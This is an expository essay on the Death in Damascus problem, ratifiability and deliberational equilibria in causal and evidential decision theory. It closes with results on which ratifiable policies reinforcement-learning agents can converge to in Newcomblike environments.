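# Death in Damascus, ratifiability and the policies that learning agents settle on

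## What is Death in Damascus, and when is a choice ratifiable?

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when outcomes are uncertain. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) introduced both the problem and the theory of choice it poses a difficulty for. A person must spend the next day in one of two cities, and a very good predictor has already acted on a forecast of which one it will be. Leaning towards either city is evidence that the other would be better. Further thought might remove this instability, as might learning by trial and error if the agent faces the problem many times. In either case, the usual account of a stable choice is ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once you take into account that you have made it.

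### The story and the payoffs

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew that their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019) reprints the passage in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* and traces it to Somerset Maugham's 1933 play *Sheppey*, and before that to tales from the ninth century or earlier, set in other cities.

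Gibbard and Harper turn the tale into a decision problem by stipulating that Death works from an appointment book. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states the city he will be in at the stated time. The entries are written weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this. Nothing he does tonight can change the entry, but where he goes is strong evidence of which city it lists.

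Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), score the outcomes as 0 for meeting Death and 10 for surviving:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city the man ends up in. If he has decided to stay, he must think it 90% likely that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he ought to flee. But once he decides to flee, he must think it 90% likely that Death will be in Aleppo. Fleeing is then worth 1 and staying is worth 9, so he ought to stay, and the same reasoning starts again.

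The man has the same problem in a milder form when he is undecided. Let s be his probability that he will stay. His probability that Death will be in Damascus is then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), or 0.1 + 0.8s, so staying is worth 9 − 8s and fleeing is worth 1 + 8s. Staying is worth more exactly when s is below one half, which is when he thinks he will probably flee. Any symmetric accuracy better than chance gives the same pattern.

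### Two kinds of expected utility

The calculation just given has already taken a side in an old dispute. It compared the two cities while holding fixed the man's opinion about where Death would be. That is how causal decision theorists proceed: they judge an act by what it can be expected to bring about. Evidential decision theorists judge it by how good the news of doing it would be. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the two formulas side by side. Write K for a state of the world that the agent cannot influence (here, Death's location), P for the agent's probabilities, and u(X, K) for the value of doing X in state K. With V for evidential and U for causal expected utility, which are Gibbard and Harper's own letters, the formulas are:

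V(X) = Σ P(K | X) × u(X, K)

U(X) = Σ P(K) × u(X, K)

Both sums run over all the states and differ only in their weights. V weights each state by its probability given that the agent does X, and U weights it by its unconditional probability.

The difference rarely matters, but it does in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make her 99% accurate. The evidential value of taking one box is then 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, so an evidential theorist takes one. A causal theorist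 takes both, because the money is already in the opaque box or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. U is therefore exactly $1,000 higher for taking both, whatever probability you give to the million being there.

Some philosophers think one-boxing is right because one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem happens to reward irrational people. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, makes their case with a smaller game in which you take one of two boxes, L or M. If the prediction was L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110; if it was M, then L is empty and M holds $10. With predictions 90% reliable, taking L has an evidential value of 90 and taking M only 20, though M always holds $10 more. Suppose an evidential theorist plays on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, who can see into both boxes. Oliver will beg for M whatever he sees. The evidential theorist takes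 L regardless, and would even let the game's producers fine Oliver $60 to avoid hearing him describe the contents, because 90 less 60 is still more than 20. This hardly seems to serve Oliver's interests, and Gallow concludes that V is the wrong measure of what to choose.

V and U differ in another way in Death in Damascus. Staying and fleeing are equally bad news for the man, each with a V of 1, so the evidential theorist remains indifferent between them. U is higher for one city at almost every moment, but which city that is changes as the man's expectations about what he will do change. Khan reports the received view that, with symmetric payoffs, neither theory in its simple form determines where he should go.

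### Ratifiable choices

The idea of ratifiability comes from Richard Jeffrey, the chief architect of evidential decision theory, who added it to the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. He wanted his theory to recommend two-boxing without bringing in causal notions. His proposal was that you should assess an act with the probabilities you think you would have if you had finally decided on it, and should decide only on acts that come out best by that assessment. Jeffrey's definition was informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that only one precise version makes sense once acts and states have been properly separated, and it is a causal one. Gallow's notation is convenient for stating it. Let U_Y(X) be the causal expected utility of X computed from the standpoint you would occupy after learning only that you had chosen Y:

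U_Y(X) = Σ P(K | Y) × u(X, K)

An option X is then ratifiable if and only if U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y) for every alternative Y.

The definition draws on both theories. As Skyrms points out, U_X(X) is V(X), so the option being tested gets its evidential value. Each rival is evaluated in the world as it probably is given that you chose X, rather than by its own evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has settled on one box therefore evaluates taking both boxes on the assumption that the million is very likely there.

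Causal theorists adopted the idea but amended it. Jeffrey had assessed a decision by the act it selects, but one can be good when the other is poor. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, driving through a flooded road may be the best act because it is the quickest way home, but deciding to drive through is a poor decision because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car. Paul Weirich in 1985 and William Harper in 1986 therefore defined ratifiability in terms of what the agent would expect given that the option is realised, and used causal expected utility throughout.

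With two options there are three cases of interest. Gallow calls a decision self-undermining when each option, once chosen, has a lower utility than the alternative:

U_X(Y) > U_X(X) and U_Y(X) > U_Y(Y)

In a self-reinforcing decision both inequalities are reversed, so each option looks better than the alternative once you have chosen it. Skyrms's example is the Nice Demon, who has predicted which of two acts you will perform and rewards you only if he was right, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. In the remaining case, one option looks better whichever you have chosen. The table gives the figures for a predictor that is 90% reliable in Damascus, 99% reliable in Newcomb's problem and infallible in the demon's case.

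| Decision | Option chosen | Its utility once chosen | Utility of the alternative then | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | 1 | 9 | No |
| Death in Damascus | Flee | 1 | 9 | No |
| Nice Demon | First act | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Nice Demon | Second act | 2 | 0 | Yes |

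Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem, as Jeffrey wanted, although two-boxers end up with far less money on average than one-boxers. The Nice Demon's first act is also ratifiable, but it yields half as much as the second. Ratifiability tests whether a choice is stable, and a stable choice can still have a poor payoff. In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, and theorists disagree about whether a rational person should then keep deliberating, pick either city, or drop the requirement that a choice be ratifiable.

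### Tossing a coin

The man could let a coin decide whether he stays. We can describe this with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state an agent may be in. The man faces only one state, so his policy is a single number q, the probability that he stays. The policy is pure if he always takes the same action (q is 0 or 1) and mixed if he randomises.

In the version that Bell and colleagues study, Death can predict the policy, and he turns up in each city with the probability that the policy gives to it. Staying is then worth 10(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 10q. The policy as a whole earns q × 10(1 − q) + (1 − q) × 10q, which is 20q(1 − q). That comes to nothing for either pure policy, to 3.75 for a policy of staying three times in four, and to 5 for an even split, which is the most any policy can earn. (A Death who always went to the likelier city would hold the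 uneven policy to 2.5, but the even split would still earn 5.)

The even split is also ratifiable. Given that the man has adopted it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so both cities are worth 5 and he would gain nothing by choosing one outright. No other policy is ratifiable. For example, if he stays three times in four, staying is worth 2.5 and fleeing is worth 7.5, so he has reason to flee more often. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the "decision" and the action drawn from it as the "act", which makes Jeffrey's distinction precise without appealing to the psychology of how people make up their minds.

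Armendt, however, warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it and then solving the revised problem instead. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that there may be penalties for randomising, and that a person can often renege if he dislikes how the coin lands. The even split is also ratifiable only because the options tie, and a small fee breaks the tie. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss a case of Arif Ahmed's in which the man can pay $1 for a coin that Death cannot foresee, while Death perfectly predicts anyone who does not buy it. If life is worth $1,000, the causal formula values the coin at $499 and always values at least one of the two cities at $500 or more. Someone who follows the formula therefore keeps the dollar and is certain to die, though buying the coin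 would have given him an even chance of living. Soares and Levinstein count this against the leading versions of causal decision theory, and it does look like a bad result.

### Predicting the policy and predicting the act

The coin helps only if Death doesn't know how it will land, though he may know the odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Learning this mixed policy doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can foresee the output of the robot's random number generator wins every game.

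The same holds in Damascus. If Death knows only that the man will toss a fair coin, Death misses him half the time and the policy is worth 5. If Death also foresees how the coin will land, he is always waiting in the right city, and the policy is worth 0, like every other policy. Soares and Levinstein describe this second case as tossing a pseudo-random coin, in which the man can find no pattern although Death knows how it will land. If Death instead predicts the man's actual destination with 90% accuracy, however the man arrives at it, every policy is worth 1 and mixing gains nothing. Bell and colleagues note that predicting the act with a fixed accuracy fits the ordinary models of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), because the expected reward then depends on the action alone. When the prediction is of the policy, the reward for the same action changes with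 how likely the agent was to take it.

The case matters for machines because a predictor may be able to read a program's probabilities from its source code, or estimate them from its past behaviour, even when it cannot predict the program's next random draw. For this reason, Bell and colleagues think a predictor of policies is more realistic than a predictor of acts where AI is concerned.

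## Where does deliberation end when every option argues against itself?

Even if the man in Damascus has no coin, or Death can foresee how it will land, he can keep deliberating. Brian Skyrms modelled this unstable kind of deliberation in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and in the simplest cases it settles.

### Skyrms's model

The deliberator keeps a running probability for each act he might end up doing. He works out the acts' causal expected utilities from his current beliefs and raises the probability of whichever act is better. That change is itself evidence about what the predictor has done, so he has to work out the utilities again. For two acts A and B, Khan writes the rule as a rate of change:

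dP(A)/dt ∝ U(A) − U(B)

The man stops deliberating when his options have equal expected utility, or when he is certain which one he will choose and it still looks best. He has then reached a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief about his own choice that further deliberation would not change.

Khan works with a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing costs 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
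|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let f be the man's probability that he will flee, and suppose that Death's forecast matches it, so that Death is in Aleppo with probability f. Staying is worth 10f, and fleeing is worth 9(1 − f) − f, or 9 − 10f. Both are worth 4.5 when f is 0.45.

If Death is instead 99% reliable, he is in Aleppo with probability 0.01 + 0.98f. This has to equal 0.45 for the utilities to match, so f is 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. Khan prints 0.474, but at that figure Khan's own table makes staying worth about 4.7 and fleeing about 4.3, and the man would still be moving towards staying. (0.474 is 9/19, the answer for an infallible Death if dying in Aleppo scored 0 instead of −1.)

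A man who revises his probabilities smoothly reaches the equilibrium from any starting point. If he revises in steps, whether he reaches it depends on their size. Suppose Death matches his probabilities, he starts at 60%, and at each step he adds a fixed multiple of the difference in utility. With a multiple of 0.02, he moves to 54%, then 50.4%, and so on down to the equilibrium at 45%. With 0.08, he swings to 36% and back to 50.4%, and the swings keep shrinking. With 0.1, he alternates between 60% and 30% forever. Armendt notes that such oscillation occurs only under stepwise rules, and that it dies out if the deliberator makes smaller revisions over time.

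Deliberation moves away from some equilibria. In the Nice Demon problem, a correct prediction earns you 1 if you do the first act and 2 if you do the second, so the acts have equal expected utility when you are two-thirds sure you will do the first. If you start out any more or less sure than that, deliberation moves you further in the same direction until you are certain, so your starting opinion determines which act you choose.

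### What to do at the resting point

At equilibrium the man is indifferent between the cities, but he still has to be in one of them tomorrow. On Khan's reading, Gibbard and Harper accept the instability as the right result because neither choice is ratifiable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, instead considered mixtures of the two acts, and one of these mixtures is ratifiable. Given the cost of fleeing and a Death who matches the man's probabilities, the man flees with 45% probability under that mixture.

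Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from a maxim, named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should never be able to predict that they will wish they had chosen otherwise. A man who simply goes to Aleppo can predict that he will wish he had stayed in Damascus. Arntzenius therefore requires a rational person to be in equilibrium all along, and Armendt quotes a passage in which Skyrms's process is only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. On this view, if you act while you think you are 45% likely to flee, that counts as performing the mixed act. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal depends on a wrong way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

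Joyce reaches the same beliefs by requiring you to use all the relevant, freely available evidence before you act. Until you reach equilibrium, each round of deliberation supplies more of it. At equilibrium, you may pick either act. You'll have grounds to regret whichever you pick, but Joyce thinks the choice can still be rational.

Armendt drops the demand for equilibrium altogether in response to a case of Andy Egan's. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and refraining 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Mary starts out fairly sure that she won't shoot, so she thinks she lacks the lesion, and shooting scores higher on the causal formula. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational. Armendt replies that Egan has kept the first verdict but changed the beliefs behind it. Once Mary inclines to shoot, she expects to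 miss, and refraining then scores higher. Her reasons may switch again. Whenever she stops, she should act on the beliefs she has then, and she may rationally stop early if thinking takes too much time or effort. Armendt's practical advice for unstable problems is "just pick", and he thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could accept it too.

This is unsatisfying for anyone who wants stable advice. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow complains that a permission which lapses as soon as you use it is no permission at all. But Gallow also proves that stability conflicts with a plausible principle. Suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, nobody pays anybody, so you would naturally decide by supposing that it doesn't. The Sure Thing Principle allows this. It says that when your choice has no influence on an event, and two acts are equally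 rational supposing the event happens, you can compare them just by supposing that it doesn't. Given two mild assumptions, no theory can satisfy that principle if its verdicts are independent of your opinion about what you will do. Removing the instability from causal decision theory therefore requires giving up the principle or one of the assumptions.

### When Death can foresee indecision

Skyrms values a state of indecision at the average value of the acts it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that this can be wrong, because Death may be able to foresee which act the indecision will end in, even if the process looks like chance to the agent. If Death can, then in the original problem, where fleeing carries no penalty, an evenly undecided man is sure to meet Death, so his state is worth 0. Yet he doesn't know where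 Death is, and thinks that going straight to either city would be worth 5. He therefore has reason to leave his indecision, but if he settles on a city he has reason to change his mind, so no state is stable.

In Schwarz's harder version of the case, Death is always right about people who stay undecided but right only 60% of the time about those who choose outright. Choosing either city outright gives the man a 40% chance of living, so that seems like the right advice. Schwarz is unsure what to conclude. Perhaps every option is forbidden, or the norms are indeterminate here, or decision theory has no answer, or it needs a backup rule for choosing among unstable states.

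In a comment on the post, Gallow replies that someone who defends equilibria shouldn't count indecision as an option. If indecision is added as an option worth 0 wherever Death is, there is still an equilibrium, which gives it no probability and each city one half. But that equilibrium is itself a state of indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an option, but answers that deliberation can still end there, in which case its drawbacks have to count. This seems right, because a man who finishes deliberating at even odds still goes somewhere, and Death can be waiting there whatever we list as options.

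The same point decides how much there is in Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), the source of the case in which a follower of the causal formula won't pay a dollar for a coin that Death cannot foresee. Schwarz's reply, a blog post of 2017 also called *Dicing with death*, separates four versions. Survival is worth 10, the coin costs a small fee d, and the causal theorist remains undecided between the cities:

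| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist's average | Evidential theorist's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal theorist does better in two of the four versions, but Ahmed had the third in mind and needs only that one. In that version, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists should recommend indecision, because an undecided man expects to die and so finds every alternative better. But they cannot recommend buying the coin either, because to a man who is sure he will buy it, riding straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival for free. This leaves them with nothing to recommend. Schwarz calls this "a little awkward", but tries to make it more acceptable by imagining that you had to give up both arms for the coin. If you were confident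 that you were about to do so, going straight to Aleppo would presumably look better.

It would, but this replaces a bad recommendation with none, and the man who buys the coin still survives half the time. Schwarz concedes that buying the coin ranks highest if we order the unstable states by expected utility.

### Deliberating with evidential utilities

The problem seems easier for evidential decision theorists when fleeing lowers the man's payoff by 1. If Death is 99% reliable, staying has an evidential value of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so the man stays. But some evidential theorists also want to justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and their method for doing so reintroduces deliberation.

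Ellery Eells argued that whatever makes an agent's act predictable can influence it only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knew those completely would learn nothing more about the prediction from the act. Simon Huttegger has modelled this "metatickle" defence as a process of deliberation. As the agent adjusts the probabilities of the acts, the probability of each state given one act and its probability given the other converge until they are equal. Evidential and causal utilities then coincide. In Newcomb's problem the agent always ends up taking both boxes.

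Khan shows that Death in Damascus is different. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the man stays, and y the same probability given that he flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so fleeing is better exactly when x + y is below 0.9. If x and y approach each other at the same speed, which Khan finds the most plausible assumption, their sum never changes, so its starting value determines the outcome. If Death is 99% reliable about both cities, the sum is 1 and the man ends up certain to stay. If Death is 99% reliable about people who stay but only 80% about people who flee, the sum is 0.81 and the man ends up certain to flee. At exactly 0.9, his probability of fleeing stays where it started. Other routes are possible, but they reach the causal theorist's mixed equilibrium only if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds. Newcomb's problem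 doesn't have this difficulty because the comparison there depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which always shrinks to zero.

The man who ends up certain that he will stay also ends up thinking Death is equally likely to be in either city, although he started out thinking Death was 99% reliable. Huttegger allows that deliberation may fail to remove the correlation between the agent's choice and the prediction if the predictor knows more about the agent than the agent does, and Death seems to be such a predictor.

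### Utility Cycle

Gallow rejects the standard causal theory partly because of instability, but *Escaping the Cycle* mentions the issue briefly and sets it aside. Its arguments rely only on a much weaker principle, Minimal CDT, which requires you to take one of two options if it would have the higher causal expected utility whichever you chose. Minimal CDT requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it does not apply to Death in Damascus because neither city meets this condition.

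The trouble comes from a decision with three boxes, A, B and C, of which you may take one. A predictor has filled them as follows, in dollars, where a minus sign means a bill:

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that the predictor foresaw it and a 10% chance of each wrong forecast. If your probabilities of taking A, B and C are a, b and c, the probability that the predictor foresaw A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c, which is 0.1 + 0.7a because the three sum to 1. The probabilities for B and C are 0.1 + 0.7b and 0.1 + 0.7c. Taking A gains 100 if the forecast was C and loses 100 if it was B, so the 0.1s cancel and U(A) is 70(c − b). Taking B gains 100 if the forecast was A and loses 100 if it was C, so U(B) is 70(a − c). Taking C gains 100 if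 the forecast was B and loses 100 if it was A, so U(C) is 70(b − a).

The payoffs are those of rock, paper, scissors, played against a forecast of your own choice. If you think you will probably take A, B looks best. If you lean towards B, C looks best, and if you lean towards C, A does. The only equilibrium is a probability of one third for each box, where every box is worth 0, and a deliberator may never reach it. Suppose your probabilities a, b and c start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and you smoothly raise or lower each in proportion to the utility of its box. Then a² + b² + c² stays constant, so you circle the equilibrium without getting any closer. If you revise in steps, you spiral outwards. Armendt warns that with more than two options a stable equilibrium isn't guaranteed.

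Gallow's objections don't concern this circling. The first step is to remove box C, which makes c equal to 0, though the predictor may still have wrongly forecast C. Then U(A) is 70a − 70 and U(B) is 70a. B is ahead by 70 whatever you expect to do, so Minimal CDT requires you to take B. By the same reasoning, you must take C over B, and A over C.

This appears to break the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that if you may not choose X when the options are X and Y, adding an irrelevant third option cannot make X permissible. Each box loses to another when only those two are available. So if you may take any of the three, you may take a box that was forbidden in one of the pairs.

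The other principle at risk is normal-form extensive-form equivalence. Under it, if you may leave X unchosen among X, Y and Z, you may also decline X in order to choose between Y and Z afterwards, provided you are sure to stay rational, keep your desires and learn nothing unexpected. Suppose you must first take or decline A, and declining leads to a choice between B and C. You would then choose C, so you are in effect deciding between A and C, and must take A. Suppose instead you must first take or decline B, and declining leads to a choice between A and C. You would then choose A, so you are in effect deciding between B and A, and must take B. In the three-way choice, if B is permissible, you may leave A unchosen, so the principle permits you to decline A in the first sequence, which minimal CDT forbids. If B isn't permissible, you may leave B unchosen, so the principle permits you to decline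 B in the second sequence, which minimal CDT also forbids.

You can also lose money. Suppose you tell an assistant to fetch A, and the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, with C no longer available. The predictor has forecast which box the assistant will finally take. Sticking with A is worth 70a − 70 and switching to B is worth 70a − 60, so you pay. Had you named B, you would have paid to switch to C, and had you named C, you would have paid to switch to A. Knowing all this in advance doesn't help. The box you end up with is worth $0 on average, so you lose an average of $60 a round. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can blame their smaller winnings on what the predictor put in the boxes. Here, though, someone indifferent between the boxes would face the same contents and keep the $60.

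### Gallow's replies

To save the two principles, Gallow asks when one decision counts as part of a larger one. A guest at the boss's house might reasonably choose soda when the options are soda and beer, but beer when whiskey is also on offer, because the whiskey changes what a beer would signal. Under Gallow's proposed condition, No New Cycles, a smaller decision is part of a larger one only if the added options form no cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. Box C forms a cycle with A and B, since you prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. C is therefore relevant to the choice between A and B, and neither principle applies.

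The condition is consistent with Minimal CDT in general, because Gallow has a theory that entails Minimal CDT and always satisfies both principles when they are understood this way. But the comparison with whiskey is loose, because whiskey changes what the guest gets by choosing beer, whereas adding C changes neither the contents of A and B nor the reliability of the forecasts. Gallow answers that C brings a new reason to prefer A to B, namely that A beats C and C beats B. Someone who already doubts that the pairwise preferences are rational is unlikely to accept a chain of them as a reason.

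The condition also fails to rescue the standard causal theory. Suppose F and F* are duplicate boxes, each holding $50 if the predictor foresaw either of them, and G holds $60 if the predictor foresaw G. The forecasts are 80% reliable. Starting from equal probabilities, F is worth $30 and G $24. Without the duplicate, equal starting probabilities make F worth $25 and G $30. So F is permissible only when its copy is on the menu, although no cycle is involved. Instability, which Gallow had set aside, matters again here.

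Gallow accepts that the $60 is lost: "No amount of quibbling about subdecisions" will get it back. The defence is that the loss is an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. Your earlier and later selves are like separate people who cannot bind one another, and each may act rationally even though together they end up worse off. Gallow adds that evidential theorists also lose money predictably in some sequences of choices. A causalist who uses this defence can no longer hold those losses against evidential theorists.

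Just as herders who are ruining a pasture would welcome an enforceable limit, you would do better, whatever the predictor foresaw, to pay anything under $60 to send the assistant away and then take the box you would have ended up with. The analogy is weaker in that herders have separate herds, whereas your two selves want the same things and share the same money, so it is less obvious why the later self should be free to ignore the earlier one's plan. Some philosophers hold that a rational person sticks to a good plan. Gallow grants that such an agent would escape the loss, and notes that causal and evidential theorists are equally free to adopt this view.

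## Which policies can a reward-learning agent settle on?

Instead of deliberating, an agent that faces Death every day can try both cities, keep a running score for each, and go more often to the city with the better score. Bell and colleagues studied this kind of learning in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. They proved that a broad class of learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, and that some of these learners never settle.

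### Environments that respond to the policy

Their main example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days presumably come out ahead because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. Now suppose a manufacturer sells large numbers of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, so journeys become much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The random trial missed this effect because it only tested careful driving when other drivers had no reason to expect it.

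Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A Newcomblike decision process lets both depend on the policy too. If π is the policy, s the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, the transition and reward functions are

T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π)

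A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count. Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem need only one state, and γ can be 0 in both, because the agent's choice doesn't change the problem it faces next.

Bell and colleagues scale down the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Taking both is therefore worth 5 more whatever the value of p. But the policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when p = 1, so the optimal policy is to always take one box.

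### How the agent learns

A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of each action's value. In a one-state problem with γ at 0, it updates the estimate after receiving a reward r:

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr

Here α is the learning rate. If α is 1/k on the kth trial of an action, Q(a) is the average of the rewards received from that action. With several states, standard methods such as Q-learning and SARSA also add to each reward the discounted value of what comes next.

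The agent stores one number per action, which averages the rewards that action earned under different policies. These rewards can differ widely, since going to Aleppo is worth 9 to an agent that goes there 10% of the time but 1 to an agent that goes there 90% of the time.

It also needs a rule for choosing. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries one of the others at random. A softmax agent uses

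π(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(b)/β)

where the sum runs over all the actions and β is a "temperature". If two estimates differ by 0.1, the agent takes the better action 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, and over 99.99% of the time at 0.01. Designers usually lower ε or β towards zero, so that the agent explores at first and later exploits what it has learned. A cooling softmax agent can still go on mixing, but only if the estimates approach each other as fast as the temperature falls. To take one of two actions twice as often as the other, it needs their estimates to differ by 0.69β.

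### Strong and weak ratifiability

The true value of an action, its q-value, depends on the policy the agent is following. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action the agent ever takes under it has the highest q-value given that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions the agent takes have the same q-value, even if an action it never takes has a higher one.

In the Coordination Game, the agent plays against an opponent who draws an action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their actions differ. If the policy chooses a with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for a and 1 − p for b. These are equal when p is one third.

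| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Weakly ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Even mix | Even mix, always stay, always flee |
| Newcomb's problem | Always both boxes | Always both boxes, always one box |
| Coordination Game | Always a, always b, a one third of the time | The same three |

The three policies in the Coordination Game earn 2, 1 and 2/3. They are the game's symmetric Nash equilibria, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Bell and colleagues point out that the same correspondence holds in any symmetric game where the opponent follows the agent's own policy.

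Every pure policy is weakly ratifiable, because it takes only one action and so has no others to compare it with. A mixed policy can be optimal without being weakly ratifiable. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives 1 more reward than the other, but both rewards fall sharply as the policy moves away from an even split, so the optimal policy takes the better action 50.5% of the time.

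### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Theorem 2 covers agents that end up almost always taking an action whose estimated value is at or very near the highest, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such an agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable. Suppose an agent in Damascus were converging on staying three times in four. Fleeing would then be the better action. The agent's estimates would come to reflect this and it would start to flee almost every time, which contradicts the assumption that it was converging on the original policy. The same argument applies to an action the agent has nearly given up, because if that action were better, the agent would learn this from occasional trials and return to it.

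The theorem requires the agent's estimates of action values to become accurate. Bell and colleagues prove that this happens for tabular agents, which store a separate estimate for every action in every state, if they use Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA and try every action infinitely often with suitable learning rates. The environment must also be continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in rewards and transitions. The theorem also applies to an agent that estimates values with a neural network if those estimates become accurate, but that isn't guaranteed. It doesn't cover agents that adjust their policy directly without estimating action values, or agents that evaluate whole policies, like the one in Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues' *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

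If the agent may stop trying some actions, its estimates only need to be accurate for the actions it keeps taking. Theorem 5 then guarantees weak ratifiability. An agent that stops taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can take one box forever, because it never finds out that taking both would earn 15 instead of 10. One-boxing is the best policy in that problem, but limited exploration also allows the worst policy in Death in Damascus, where an agent that stops trying Aleppo can go on meeting Death in Damascus forever.

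By Theorem 3, every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof assigns to each policy π the set of policies that use only actions that are best given π. This set is never empty, and any mixture of two of its members is also a member. Because the environment is continuous, an action that is best given every policy in a convergent sequence is also best given the limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it strongly ratifiable.

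Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. For example, Death might always go to the city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. An agent that chooses each city with equal probability would then do better by going to Aleppo, and an agent that favours one city would do better by going to the other. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic, because a predictor that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour reacts only slightly to small changes in them.

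### Why a ratifiable policy can be out of reach

An ε-greedy agent can never settle in Death in Damascus. The only strongly ratifiable policy is the even mix, but at any moment this agent gives nearly all the probability to one city. A softmax agent can mix evenly, so one might expect it to do better in general. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that it can fail too. There are three actions in a cycle, with a₁ following a₃, and the expected reward of each is

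R(aᵢ) = π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 × 13³ × π(aᵢ) × B

where B is the product of the three amounts by which the actions' probabilities exceed one quarter. If any probability is below one quarter, B is zero.

The even mix is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Close to it, however, an action's reward rises with its own probability. At the even mix B is 1/1728, so if one action becomes slightly more likely, the second term raises its reward by about five times the increase. The agent then takes that action still more often and moves away from the even mix. Further out B is zero, and the first term pushes the agent back towards the middle, so it has nowhere to settle. (The strength of the bonus matters: at one twentieth of the size, the even mix would attract the agent.)

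Theorem 6 makes this precise. With probability 1, an agent's policy never converges if the agent tries every action infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and needs ever smaller differences in estimated value to produce a given difference in the probabilities of choosing those actions. A softmax agent meets the last condition if its temperature falls to zero.
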